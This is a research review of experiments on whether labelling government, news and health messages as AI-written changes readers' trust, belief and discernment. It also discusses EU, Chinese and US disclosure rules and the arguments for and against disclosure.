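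The gains were largest for politeness and smallest for clarity, which suggests that they came more from tone than from explanation. Disclosure could therefore reduce them, because an expression of concern may seem empty once the reader learns that AI wrote it, while a clear sentence stays clear. Nakano and colleagues found the largest drops for personal writing, and a reply to a complaint is more personal than a fact sheet.

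The standard error for trust implies that answers had a standard deviation of about one point, so the gain is about 0.26 SD. Toff and Simon found that a label lowered trust in an invented news outlet by 0.19 SD. A drop of that size would leave a net gain of 0.07 SD. In Schilke and Reimann's study of a dismissal letter, trust in the sender fell by 0.46 SD, and a drop that large would turn the gain into a loss of 0.20 SD. Hiding the AI is not clearly safer, since the CDC was rated 0.36 SD less trustworthy when its use of AI was exposed. These studies used different questions in different countries, so this rough calculation shows only that the net effect could be positive or negative.

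The Chinese results have other limits. Participants judged answers to other people's letters, and someone whose own complaint remains unresolved may care less about courtesy. About 80% had an undergraduate degree and 73% were 35 or younger. Some p-values in the paper's separate tests for each type of exchange also look too small. For service requests, the paper reports a 0.02-point rise in clarity as significant at p < 0.001, but about 130 ratings of each version are far too few to detect such a small difference. The adjusted results in the table are safer to rely on.

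Zhang and Nie also tested the reverse case, using GPT-4o to reword the citizens' messages and asking 214 civil servants to rate them. The civil servants found the reworded messages more polite (+0.52), more respectful (+0.39) and slightly clearer (+0.15). Their sense that they needed to reply with empathy fell by 0.11 points, which was not significant overall (p = 0.07). For complaints, the average rating of that need fell from 3.50 to 3.24. Using AI to soften an angry letter may make the official who reads it more comfortable but less concerned.

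Officials may be willing to let AI handle empathic contact with clients. In *Why do civil servants delegate empathic engagement with clients*, a preregistered choice experiment with 300 German civil servants, the AI's ability to serve clients well mattered more to the decision to delegate than efficiency or the organisation's norms.

### Words in a politician's name

Readers may care more about who wrote a legislator's speech or letter than who wrote a reply from a tax office, because the legislator speaks as a person and the tax office as an institution. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research by Valgarðsson and colleagues in which citizens valued authenticity in politicians more than competence or even integrity. An AI label could therefore harm a politician more than an agency that people value for its expertise.

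Politicians have long had speechwriters, which may limit the damage. The same paper raises other objections to AI speechwriting, namely that the text may contain biases or falsehoods and may not reflect what the politician means. It also reports that a large set of linguistic features could reliably identify AI-generated text in parliamentary material. Parliaments publish what their members say, so anyone with such a method could search years of speeches. A politician who hides AI use therefore runs a greater risk of exposure than the sender of a private email.

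*Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people rated AI's answers to debate questions as more authentic and relevant than the politicians' own. An "authentic" rating can therefore describe how a text sounds, whoever wrote it. Disclosure changes what readers know about the author but not how the text sounds, and they may then use "authentic" to mean something else.

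In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), participants answered questions about AI in public debate before learning that AI had written some of the material. Most doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable, yet most supported its use if politicians disclosed it and people knew how the system had been developed. People can support open use of AI and still give less weight to messages labeled as AI-written.

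### Government reports

Government reports usually have no individual author, and few people have to read them. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports*, published online in *Public Policy and Administration* in December 2025, studied one kind, which governments use to describe possible futures and prepare for them. The preregistered experiment, with 307 participants, tested how actual and perceived authorship affected how convincing a report was and how willing people were to read it.

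Researchers can estimate the effects of the text and the label in one experiment by testing AI-written and human-written messages, each credited either to AI or to people.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect a typical label penalty of 0.2 SD. If half of the 307 participants believed that AI was the author, it had only about a 42% chance of detecting a penalty of that size, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 SD.

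*Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of design with blogs that summarised academic papers on food policy. Its 366 participants, in eleven countries in Africa and Asia, came mainly from social media and a food policy institute's mailing lists. Some read a researcher's blog and others read one that ChatGPT had written from the same paper. Each blog came with a randomly assigned statement that either credited a team of researchers or disclosed AI use, so some of the statements were false.

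The AI's blogs used simpler language, but participants rated them lower than the researchers' blogs when the authorship statement credited people. The gap disappeared when the statement disclosed the AI. Neither who wrote the blog nor what the statement said detectably changed how likely people were to use the research.

This result is unusual, because most labels have lowered ratings or left them unchanged. Keenan and colleagues argue that effort signals quality, that AI makes effort hard to judge, and that an honest statement removes the doubt. But every blog in the experiment came with a statement. The participants who marked down the AI's blogs had been told that people wrote them, so the statement gave them no reason for doubt. They may have sensed a mismatch between the style and the byline. The result could also be due to chance, because with about 90 people in each group, the experiment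 could reliably detect only changes of about 0.6 SD or more in the effect of the text.

The disclosure also went well beyond a bare label, stating that the researchers had reviewed and edited the content and took full responsibility for it. A government could put the same statement in a report, but the result would not transfer directly. The blogs carried no institution's branding, and many readers worked with research, so they may have been used to such statements from academic journals.

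For reports, reduced interest is a bigger problem than reduced belief. The label that Wang and colleagues tested slightly lowered interest in a policy. A taxpayer will open a demand for payment with or without a label, but someone who is only mildly curious about a 60-page report can easily leave it unopened.

### Warnings

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. People trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When the two sources agreed, people's trust and their intention to protect themselves both increased. When the sources conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning. The researchers attribute this partly to anticipated regret, meaning that people expected to regret ignoring a warning that proved right.

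In these experiments, AI is a competing source, as it is in the comparison of Germany's vaccination committee with ChatGPT. The results therefore do not show how people would react if a weather agency used AI to draft its own alert.

The behaviour in the conflicting cases suggests why a label might lower belief in an urgent warning without changing what people do. Suppose leaving home causes one unit of trouble and staying through a flood causes 50. Leaving makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 2%. If a label lowers a reader's confidence in the warning from 60% to 50%, the reader should still leave. Now suppose a mild wind warning advises people to cancel a trip, which also causes one unit of trouble but prevents only 1.8 if the warning is right. Cancelling makes sense above about 56%, so the same fall in confidence would change the decision. On this reasoning, labels would do the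 most harm to minor warnings, which agencies also send more often.

People do not calculate like this during an emergency, and even those who decide to leave may lose time if they doubt the alert and first check another website or call a neighbour. A survey that asks only whether people would evacuate cannot measure that delay. The delay might be shorter when a labelled alert matches the siren and the television news, since people would have less reason to check it.

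### When the warning is wrong

Label experiments mostly use accurate messages, so they measure how much disclosure reduces belief when the message contains no errors. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, reports that emergency managers worry about AI's accuracy and how well it handles context and culture. It warns that a message sent to thousands of people can do more harm than good if it contains one small formatting error. Managers who try AI tools become more willing to adopt them, so these errors are a practical concern.

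An error could change the effect of a label as well as lower trust in general. At a communication conference in July 2025, researchers presented an experiment designed to test this. The design called for 420 people from a densely populated, disaster-prone community to see a hurricane alert in a simulated social media feed. The alert would come from an AI or a human source and would contain either correct instructions or a shelter address and route that local people could easily recognise as wrong. The invented ratings below illustrate what comparing the four groups can reveal.

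| Credibility of the alert (1–7, invented figures) | Correct alert | Wrong shelter address | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 5.8 | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| AI source | 5.6 | 3.3 | −2.3 |
| Loss from the AI source | −0.2 | −0.7 | |

In this example, the AI source lowers credibility by 0.2 points when the alert is correct and by 0.7 when it is wrong. An experiment with only correct alerts would detect the 0.2 but miss the additional 0.5. The researchers only predicted this pattern, expecting people to find AI alerts less credible and to judge AI's mistakes more harshly than human ones. Their experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. With about 105 people in each group, the additional loss would have to exceed half an SD to have an 80% chance of being detected.

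The prediction is plausible because people may expect a machine to be accurate and see its mistake as a fault that will recur, while they forgive a tired official for a single slip. If the agency had promised human review, the reaction could be worse, because a wrong address would suggest that nobody checked. But readers might instead blame the software and think less badly of the agency. The difference matters most when the agency sends its next warning, and an experiment that collects ratings right after one alert cannot show whether people would ignore the next one.

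### Where the news and health results carry over

The experiments differ in whether people knew AI was involved and, if they did, whether they saw it as the government's tool or as another source.

| Kind of message | Experiment | Role of the AI | Did readers learn about the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health post | CDC experiment | Agency's tool | Some did |
| Legislator's reply | Kreps and Jakesch | Office's tool | Some did |
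| Official's reply | Zhang and Nie | Officials' tool | No |
| Research summary | Keenan and colleagues | Tool of unnamed researchers | Some did |
| Disaster warning | *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* | Separate source | Yes |

The news and health results apply best to routine public information, such as posts and leaflets. The CDC experiment tested messages of this kind from a real agency and found a drop in credibility close to the one for news. The results may also apply to published reports, although the evidence there is mixed and comes from small samples.

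The findings are a poor guide to replies from government offices. A disclosed AI reply might earn less trust than a personal letter but more than a form letter, so the effect depends on what the office would otherwise send. Kreps and Jakesch's study supports the comparison with form letters. The evidence for a likely trust penalty relative to a personal letter comes from studies of individuals' emails and letters, and that penalty may be larger than the one for news.

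It is too early to say whether AI labels weaken government persuasion. The policy arguments that stayed persuasive under an AI label had no named sender, whereas a government arguing for its own tax reform has an obvious interest in the outcome. Readers may already discount what it says, in which case a label could make little difference, or they may see the label as one more sign that officials are trying to manage them.

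The evidence cannot show whether an AI label on an official warning would make anyone slower to leave home. There is even less evidence on letters that announce a decision, such as a refused benefit or a tax penalty. Research by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that people will care whether they can challenge the decision, so a letter that discloses AI drafting may also need to state who made the decision and how to appeal.

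## Do labels help readers tell true from false?

An AI label does harm if it makes people doubt a genuine flood warning, and good if it makes them doubt a fake one. Governments require labels partly to protect people from fakes. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that the EU's rules aim to limit disinformation, and that China adopted its rules as part of a campaign against harmful online content.

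Labels help readers tell true from false if they increase discernment, the ability to believe true messages more than false ones. Researchers can measure discernment as average belief in true items minus average belief in false items. Suppose readers rate how much they believe posts from 1 to 7. If a label lowers the ratings of only the false posts by 0.3 points, discernment rises by 0.3 points, but if it lowers all ratings by that amount, discernment doesn't change.

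| Invented example | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Label lowers both | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Label lowers only false posts | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Label lowers only true posts | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

When a label lowers belief in true and false messages equally, readers become more sceptical but no better at telling them apart. Altay and Gilardi found this pattern for headlines. Such a label might still be useful on a platform full of fakes, because people would believe fewer falsehoods. An agency that publishes only accurate messages would be believed less and gain nothing in return.

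### False science posts in China

In one experiment, an AI label sharply reduced readers' ability to tell true posts from false ones. In spring 2024, researchers asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts written in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. The posts covered food safety and disease prevention, and participants knew that some were wrong. GPT-4 wrote all eight from articles on an official site that debunks rumours. Four kept the science from the articles, and four imitated the rumours. The survey software randomly chose whether each post carried a red line at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

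The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of the range, which is close to the drops in the news experiments. But it raised the credibility of false posts. The published coefficients imply a rise of about 0.71 points, so the credibility gap between accurate and false posts shrank by about 0.92. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the gap without labels was about two points, the label removed nearly half of it.

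The researchers suggest that the label made rumours seem objective, because people associate machines with facts, and made accurate explanations seem cold and less expert. They did not measure either perception. The label might also have made people less sure of their judgement, which would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. That would not easily explain why ratings of the false posts moved more than three times as far as ratings of the accurate ones.

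The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI. It still raised the credibility of false posts about food among these people, but by less than among others.

The study used only four false posts, so the result could depend on those particular rumours. The researchers found no significant variation between posts, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few to detect much. They also tested only one wording. "Detected" suggests that a platform caught the author using AI, whereas an agency would be disclosing it voluntarily. The researchers deliberately picked rumours that were not very convincing, so the false posts had plenty of room to gain credibility.

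### Health news and advertisements

Li and Yang ran a similar experiment on the same Chinese recruitment platform in April 2024 and found that labels had almost no effect on belief. Each of the 800 participants read four health-related texts, an accurate and an inaccurate version of both a news report and an advertisement. People wrote the accurate texts, and ChatGPT wrote the inaccurate ones. Half the participants saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" at the lower left of every text.

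The table averages the news reports and advertisements. The discernment figures come from the unrounded averages.

| Average rating (1–7) | Accurate texts | Inaccurate texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, no label | 5.33 | 4.17 | 1.16 |
| Perceived accuracy, AI label | 5.31 | 4.18 | 1.13 |
| Message credibility, no label | 5.40 | 4.07 | 1.34 |
| Message credibility, AI label | 5.32 | 4.05 | 1.27 |
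| Willingness to share, no label | 5.07 | 3.73 | 1.34 |
| Willingness to share, AI label | 4.88 | 3.83 | 1.05 |

With the label, the gap in perceived accuracy between accurate and inaccurate texts shrank by 0.04 points (interval from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.17). That rules out a loss of discernment close to the one in the Weibo-style experiment. But the label narrowed the gap in willingness to share by 0.29 points (interval 0.08 to 0.50), because people became less willing to share the accurate texts and slightly more willing to share the inaccurate ones.

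Li and Yang recruited everyone in the labelled group before anyone in the unlabelled group, so the two groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. They also did not check whether participants noticed the label, which was in a corner. In the Weibo-style experiment, the label probably stood out because it was red, at the top, and shown on only some of the posts each person saw. The evidence that labels make false health posts more believable therefore comes mainly from one experiment with a conspicuous label.

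### Describing the process or warning of harm

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the claim the image implied, for example, that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

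| Label or wording | Change in belief (SD units) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| October: "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| October: "Manipulated" | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| October: "False" | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| December: adding that AI generated the image | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| December: adding that the image "could mislead people" | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.08 |
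| December: both statements together | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

In October, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but "False" did not lower it significantly more. In December, telling participants that AI had made the image reduced belief about as much as warning them that it could mislead. Participants also reported that every label, including those that described only how the image was made, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. Readers seem to treat information about how an image was made as information about its accuracy.

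Sharing followed a different pattern. The "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on willingness to share in either experiment, while the other labels reduced it in October. A warning would therefore work better for slowing the spread of a fake, but it makes no sense on an accurate message.

These experiments tested only false claims, so any fall in belief was an improvement. They cannot show whether the labels would have lowered belief in true claims just as much.

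### True claims with AI images

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by varying the image and the claim separately. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked them whether each claim was true. Half the claims were true, and half the images were AI-generated rather than human-made. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong one time in three.

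Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9%) than when they were not (82.1%). But people in the two groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants apparently took a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

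The researchers measured discernment with d′, which compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell the two apart. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small drop that was only just significant (p = 0.046). For example, someone who accepts 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones has a d′ of about 0.48, and someone who accepts 40% and 25% has a d′ of about 0.42. People were already poor at the task and inclined to reject most claims, and the labels made them slightly worse at it.

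Fact-checking sites had too few true claims with AI images, so the researchers created some by rewriting the captions of misleading posts to make them true. They also told participants that the task was to identify false claims, which may have encouraged participants to look for clues in the labels.

Studies differ on whether labeling AI images changes how much people believe them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labels lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. But in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's views of who had made the images without changing how true they thought the images were. This is how a purely descriptive label should work, and it shows that readers do not always confuse an image's origin with its accuracy.

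### Posts without a label

If only some AI-made posts carry labels, readers may assume that unlabelled posts are human-made or even verified. Earlier researchers found a similar effect with fact-checking labels, which made unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. No platform can identify all AI content, so many AI-made posts will go unlabelled.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured this effect with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and rated whether the event shown had taken place. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labeled images, by 0.27 and 0.28 SD. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled images rose by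 0.057 SD (interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of those drops.

Belief rose more for real photographs (0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not significant), although the difference between these gains was not significant. Belief fell by about 0.09 for each of the three labelled fakes and rose by 0.011 for each of the three unlabelled ones, so belief in the fakes fell by about 0.04 on average. Discernment, the gap between belief in real photographs and belief in fakes, therefore improved by about 0.06.

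The labels helped here because every AI image in the experiment showed something that had not happened. They did not help in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, where half the AI images accompanied true claims. An AI label can improve discernment when AI content is mostly false and reduce it when much of that content is true.

Other studies have mixed findings on whether labelling only some content makes the rest seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that it did, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. The effect may differ between text and images.

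Many people also do not assume that an unlabelled image is real. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67.3% of the participants who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted that answer. Still, many people in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues believed that the real photograph was AI-generated, so a missing label does not guarantee trust.

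### What a label can tell readers about accuracy

An AI label is a reason to doubt a message only if AI-written messages are false more often than others. If 5% of the human-written posts on a social network are false, compared with 20% of the AI-written ones, readers have good reason to be more careful with labeled posts. But if a health agency's experts check every message, and 1% contain an error whether staff or AI wrote the draft, the label gives no information about accuracy, and readers who believe a message less because of it are making a mistake.

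Readers don't know the agency's error rate, so they may judge its leaflets by what they have learned from social media. Their caution would be partly justified if AI drafts contained more errors after review. But if the error rate rose from 1% to 2%, readers should be only slightly less confident in each message, and the label would not show which messages were wrong.

Honest senders are also more likely than dishonest ones to label their messages. An agency that follows the rules labels its accurate post about a vaccine, while someone spreading a rumour about the same vaccine has an incentive to leave the label off. If the label lowers belief in the agency's post by 0.2 SD and its absence raises belief in the rumour by 0.05 SD, the gap in belief between the two shrinks by 0.25 SD. The rumour's gain is uncertain, especially for text, but the gap would shrink by 0.2 SD even without it.

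## What the evidence implies for disclosure rules

A disclosure rule mostly affects honest publishers, because people spreading false rumours will ignore it. Lawmakers still have to decide what honest publishers should have to tell readers, and each institution has to decide whether to disclose more.

### The European Union's rule for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its fourth paragraph, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty applies to public authorities as well as companies, and matters of public interest include politics, public services, public health and consumer safety. The guidelines are not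 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The duty has an exception that many careful institutions could use. A publisher needs no label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text, and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed it or an editor has had real control over it. The review must address the substance and include fact-checking, so a grammar check or quick approval is not enough.

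The first four examples in the table are the Commission's own, and the last two follow from its definitions.

| AI-written message | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A weather institute's post warning of a storm, with no human review | Yes | It informs the public about safety |
| A public safety warning that an official approved | No | The agency reviewed it and takes responsibility |
| An unreviewed police warning about a terrorist threat | No, if a law authorises this use of AI | Law enforcement has its own exception |
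| A newspaper's summary of a town council decision, with no editor's check | Yes | Nobody reviewed it |
| A flu fact sheet in which staff corrected only the spelling | Yes | The review was superficial |
| A letter to one resident about a benefit claim | No | The agency did not publish it |

If AI changes the substance of a text after approval, the exception no longer applies. Suppose a doctor approves a leaflet on measles and a press officer then has AI condense it into an Instagram post. The agency must either have someone review the post or label it. The exception covers only text, so an AI-made picture of a real street under water needs a label if people could mistake it for a photograph, even if an official approved it.

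Human review takes time, which matters most for urgent warnings. A weather institute that sends automatic alerts overnight can either wake an official to approve them or label them as AI-written. Experiments have not measured whether the label would delay readers' reactions more than waiting for approval would delay the alert.

Under this rule, a label on text should usually mean that no qualified person checked it. Many readers already assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything, and in the EU that may become roughly correct. The label would then be a better guide to accuracy than if it appeared on every text made with any help from AI. But an agency that voluntarily labels a carefully reviewed leaflet could mislead readers who have learned the EU meaning, unless it also says who reviewed the leaflet.

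The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this duty or its starting date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the only part of Article 50 that changed was the paragraph on codes of practice. A separate duty requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

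The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is voluntary and gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI labelling rules. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), a text label belongs at or above the top of the text, near the headline or in the colophon, the part of a publication that lists its publisher. Publishers can use a plain "AI" icon or one that adds "generated" or "modified". In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included one of these words. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and EU institutions up to €750,000.

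Where the law requires a label, a site-wide notice like the CDC's would probably not be enough. Readers must get the information by the time they first see the text, and the European Commission rejects disclosures that are easy to miss, such as those in terms of use or behind layers of menus.

### China and the United States

On 1 September 2025, China began enforcing labelling measures that require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data (Caixin Global, *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse*, 2025). The chatbot Qingyan now adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy from it. AI services must put visible labels on content that could mislead or confuse the public (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*). Article 4 allows a text's label to go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle (translated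 in Sidley, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

China's labelling measures also require people who post AI-made content online to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The requirements for officials are less clear. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the measures as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

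The United States has taken a looser approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI promoted watermarking, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025, which Pawelczyk and colleagues say created uncertainty. Some states have their own rules. California's Senate Bill 896, passed in 2024, requires state agencies to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits, and to explain how to reach a human employee. It therefore covers individual letters, which the EU's rule for published text does not.

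### What newsrooms disclose and what readers ask for

Nielsen Norman Group reproduces a notice that KXAN, an NBC-affiliated television station, puts at the bottom of some articles. According to the notice, KXAN's journalists gathered all the facts, AI helped convert the article into its current format, and staff edited and approved the result. Readers learn what the AI did and who checked its work, but only if they read to the end of the article.

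A notice like this is only as reliable as the review behind it. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure. If a newsroom doubles its output with AI and keeps the same number of editors, each article carries the same notice but gets half as much of the editors' attention.

Large majorities of readers in the Trusting News survey wanted this kind of information. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% of people surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. That survey took place in late 2026 in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States.

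In the same survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in search results in the past week, more than twice the 24% who had seen a label on AI-made content. The share exposed to labels may be higher, since many readers miss or forget them.

Simon also reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. This figure doesn't contradict the 12%, because people who choose to ask a chatbot may be more favourable to AI than other people. But it suggests that many people object less to AI itself than to publishers using it to do their work.

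People who ask for disclosure may still think less of an institution that provides it, as in the small experiment by Prajod and colleagues. The two responses are consistent if people want to know about AI use so that they can avoid it or read more carefully, in which case a label that lowers their trust is still useful to them.

### Disclosure as a right

One argument for disclosure does not depend on whether it raises or lowers trust:

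1. People are entitled to know facts that would reasonably affect how far they rely on a public message.
2. Many people would rely less on a message if they knew that AI had written it.
3. The institution knows how it produced the message, and readers usually can't tell.

The institution should tell readers when AI wrote a message, even if some then doubt accurate advice. The European Commission justifies its disclosure rules by saying that knowing about AI helps people make informed decisions and protects their autonomy. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) add in *Transparency is More Than a Label* that AI tools make professional decisions in journalism harder to see.

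The best objection concerns the word "reasonably". Some readers would also rely less on a leaflet if they knew an intern or a marketing firm had drafted it, yet few people think an agency wrongs them by leaving this out. A leaflet's reliability depends on whether an expert checked it and whether somebody is accountable for mistakes. If so, the AI's role matters only when it changes one of those things.

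Defenders of the right to disclosure can reply that people expect some human to have understood the message and meant it. This reply is strong for a letter of condolence but weak for a list of clinic opening hours. A bare label can mislead readers into thinking that AI did all the work, so the right better supports a duty to explain who did what.

### Disclosure to protect long-run trust

An agency may also disclose out of self-interest. It will need people to believe its warnings for decades, some hidden AI use will eventually come out, and exposure damages trust more than early disclosure does.

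Nobody knows how often undisclosed AI authorship is exposed, and the evidence that exposure does harm comes mainly from one experiment that also accused the CDC of secrecy. The harm from disclosure is uncertain too. Nielsen Norman Group describes a game by Purcell and colleagues in which people read a stranger's message and then decided how much real money to send the writer. Labelling the message as AI-assisted reduced neither the amount they sent nor their trust in the writer. The writers were individuals, so the result is weak evidence about agencies.

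In the CDC experiment, an AI label lowered message credibility by 0.18 points, and exposure of undisclosed AI use lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.51, both on seven-point scales. An agency that discloses its AI use takes the credibility loss for certain, while one that hides it takes the trustworthiness loss only if someone finds out. If a point of credibility matters as much as a point of trustworthiness, hiding does less damage on average when the chance of exposure is below 0.18 ÷ 0.51, or about 35%.

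If the two estimates are independent, sampling error alone gives this threshold a plausible range of about 19% to 67%. Counting the losses differently moves it even further.

| How the agency counts the losses | Cost of disclosing | Cost of exposure | Hiding costs less if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in points, equally weighted | 0.18 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Both in SD units | 0.22 | 0.36 | 61% |
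| Only trust in the agency counts | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Trust in the agency counts three times as much | 0.18 | 1.53 | 12% |
| Exposure also costs ten other agencies 0.05 points each | 0.18 | 1.01 | 18% |

The third row uses the drop in the CDC's trustworthiness among people who saw labels. That drop was close to zero, so an agency that cares mainly about its reputation has almost no reason to hide its AI use. Agencies have more reason to hide it if they care mainly about whether people believe today's post. The last row is an invented example of harm to other institutions. Readers who learn that one agency hid its use of AI may start to suspect the rest, and an agency that ignores this harm will hide AI use more often than is good for everyone.

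The calculation also covers only a single message. Suppose an agency never labels its posts, each post has a 1% chance of being exposed as AI-written, and exposure lowers belief in every later post by 0.51 points. Over 50 posts, labelling lowers belief by a total of 9 points, while hiding AI authorship lowers it by about 5.4 on average, because exposure usually comes late or not at all. Over 100 posts, the totals are 18 points for labelling and about 18.7 for hiding. A short campaign could therefore lose less belief by hiding AI authorship, but a permanent agency probably would not, unless people forgive or forget.

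The chance that undisclosed AI use will be exposed may also be rising. AI companies that sign the EU code agree to put hidden watermarks in longer texts and to provide a tool that detects them. PPC Land reports that the companies can limit the text detector to verified users, but these include journalists and fact-checkers, the people most likely to publish what they find. Even if an institution lawfully omits a label because its staff reviewed the text, it could still face a news story about hidden AI use.

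Finally, the calculation counts deception as harmful only if someone discovers it. An agency that followed it would hide its AI use at a 30% chance of exposure and disclose it at 40%, although hiding it would deceive readers just as much at either probability. The policy would fail if the agency announced it. Leaving out a detail that the agency thinks unimportant is different, because the agency would lose nothing by explaining that choice in public.

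### The case for leaving the label off health advice

Some health officials might accept all this and still object to a label on vaccine advice. They could argue that the label lowers belief in an accurate message, and that some people who believe it less will not follow it. If experts have checked the text, AI drafting has not made it less accurate, so the label does this harm without giving readers a good reason to doubt the message.

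The link between belief and action is the least certain. Experiments have not found that AI labels make written policy arguments less persuasive, but they could not rule out a 10% reduction. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people and raises vaccination by two percentage points, or 20,000 people. A 10% smaller effect would mean 2,000 fewer vaccinations, a difference too small for most experiments to detect but one that matters to a health agency.

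The common comparison between omitting AI authorship and hiding a vaccine's side effects is unfair. Disclosing either can put people off, but side effects bear directly on the decision to be vaccinated, and the authorship of a checked leaflet does not. A stronger objection to omitting AI authorship is that the agency decides whether its own checking was good enough, when it has an interest in the answer and readers can't verify it. If the review fails, the agency has also removed a signal that might have made readers more careful. Prajod and colleagues found that participants checked an article's sources least often when it carried no disclosure, though the undisclosed articles always came first.

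EU law largely accepts the officials' argument but makes someone responsible for the text. The European Commission advises publishers that use the exception to make the responsible person's or organisation's identity and contact details easy to find. Readers then have someone to complain to, but these details don't show that AI was involved.

### When an institution should not use AI

An institution could avoid losing trust through disclosure by writing the message itself. If it ought to disclose AI use, and the loss of trust would outweigh the time or money saved, it should not use AI. The time saved must include the time spent on review. An official who spends an hour checking a draft that would have taken 90 minutes to write saves only half an hour, which may not justify any loss of trust.

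In this argument, the alternative to an AI draft is the same message written by staff, but staff may not have time to write it. A county with one translator might publish flu advice in two languages by hand, or in twelve with AI and paid reviewers. People who read only one of the other ten languages would get either a labelled leaflet or none. In one Trusting News experiment, disclosing AI translation made almost no difference to trust, so labelling the leaflets may reduce trust only slightly.

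The argument is strongest when the purpose of a message is to show personal attention. A minister's letter to a bereaved family has little value if nobody thought about the family while writing it. Using AI saves perhaps 20 minutes but risks removing that attention, which is all the letter offers. Routine messages, such as reminders about bin collections, don't carry this risk.

### Comparing the designs

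| Design | What the evidence suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on every message that AI helped write | Small drop in message credibility, little detectable loss of persuasion, some protection against exposure | Many readers think AI did everything |
| Site-wide notice | Probably little effect on belief, because few readers see it | Critics can call it small print, and it would probably not meet the EU duty |
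| Statement of human responsibility | Addresses what readers ask for, but experiments on review statements have given mixed results | Misleading if the review was superficial |
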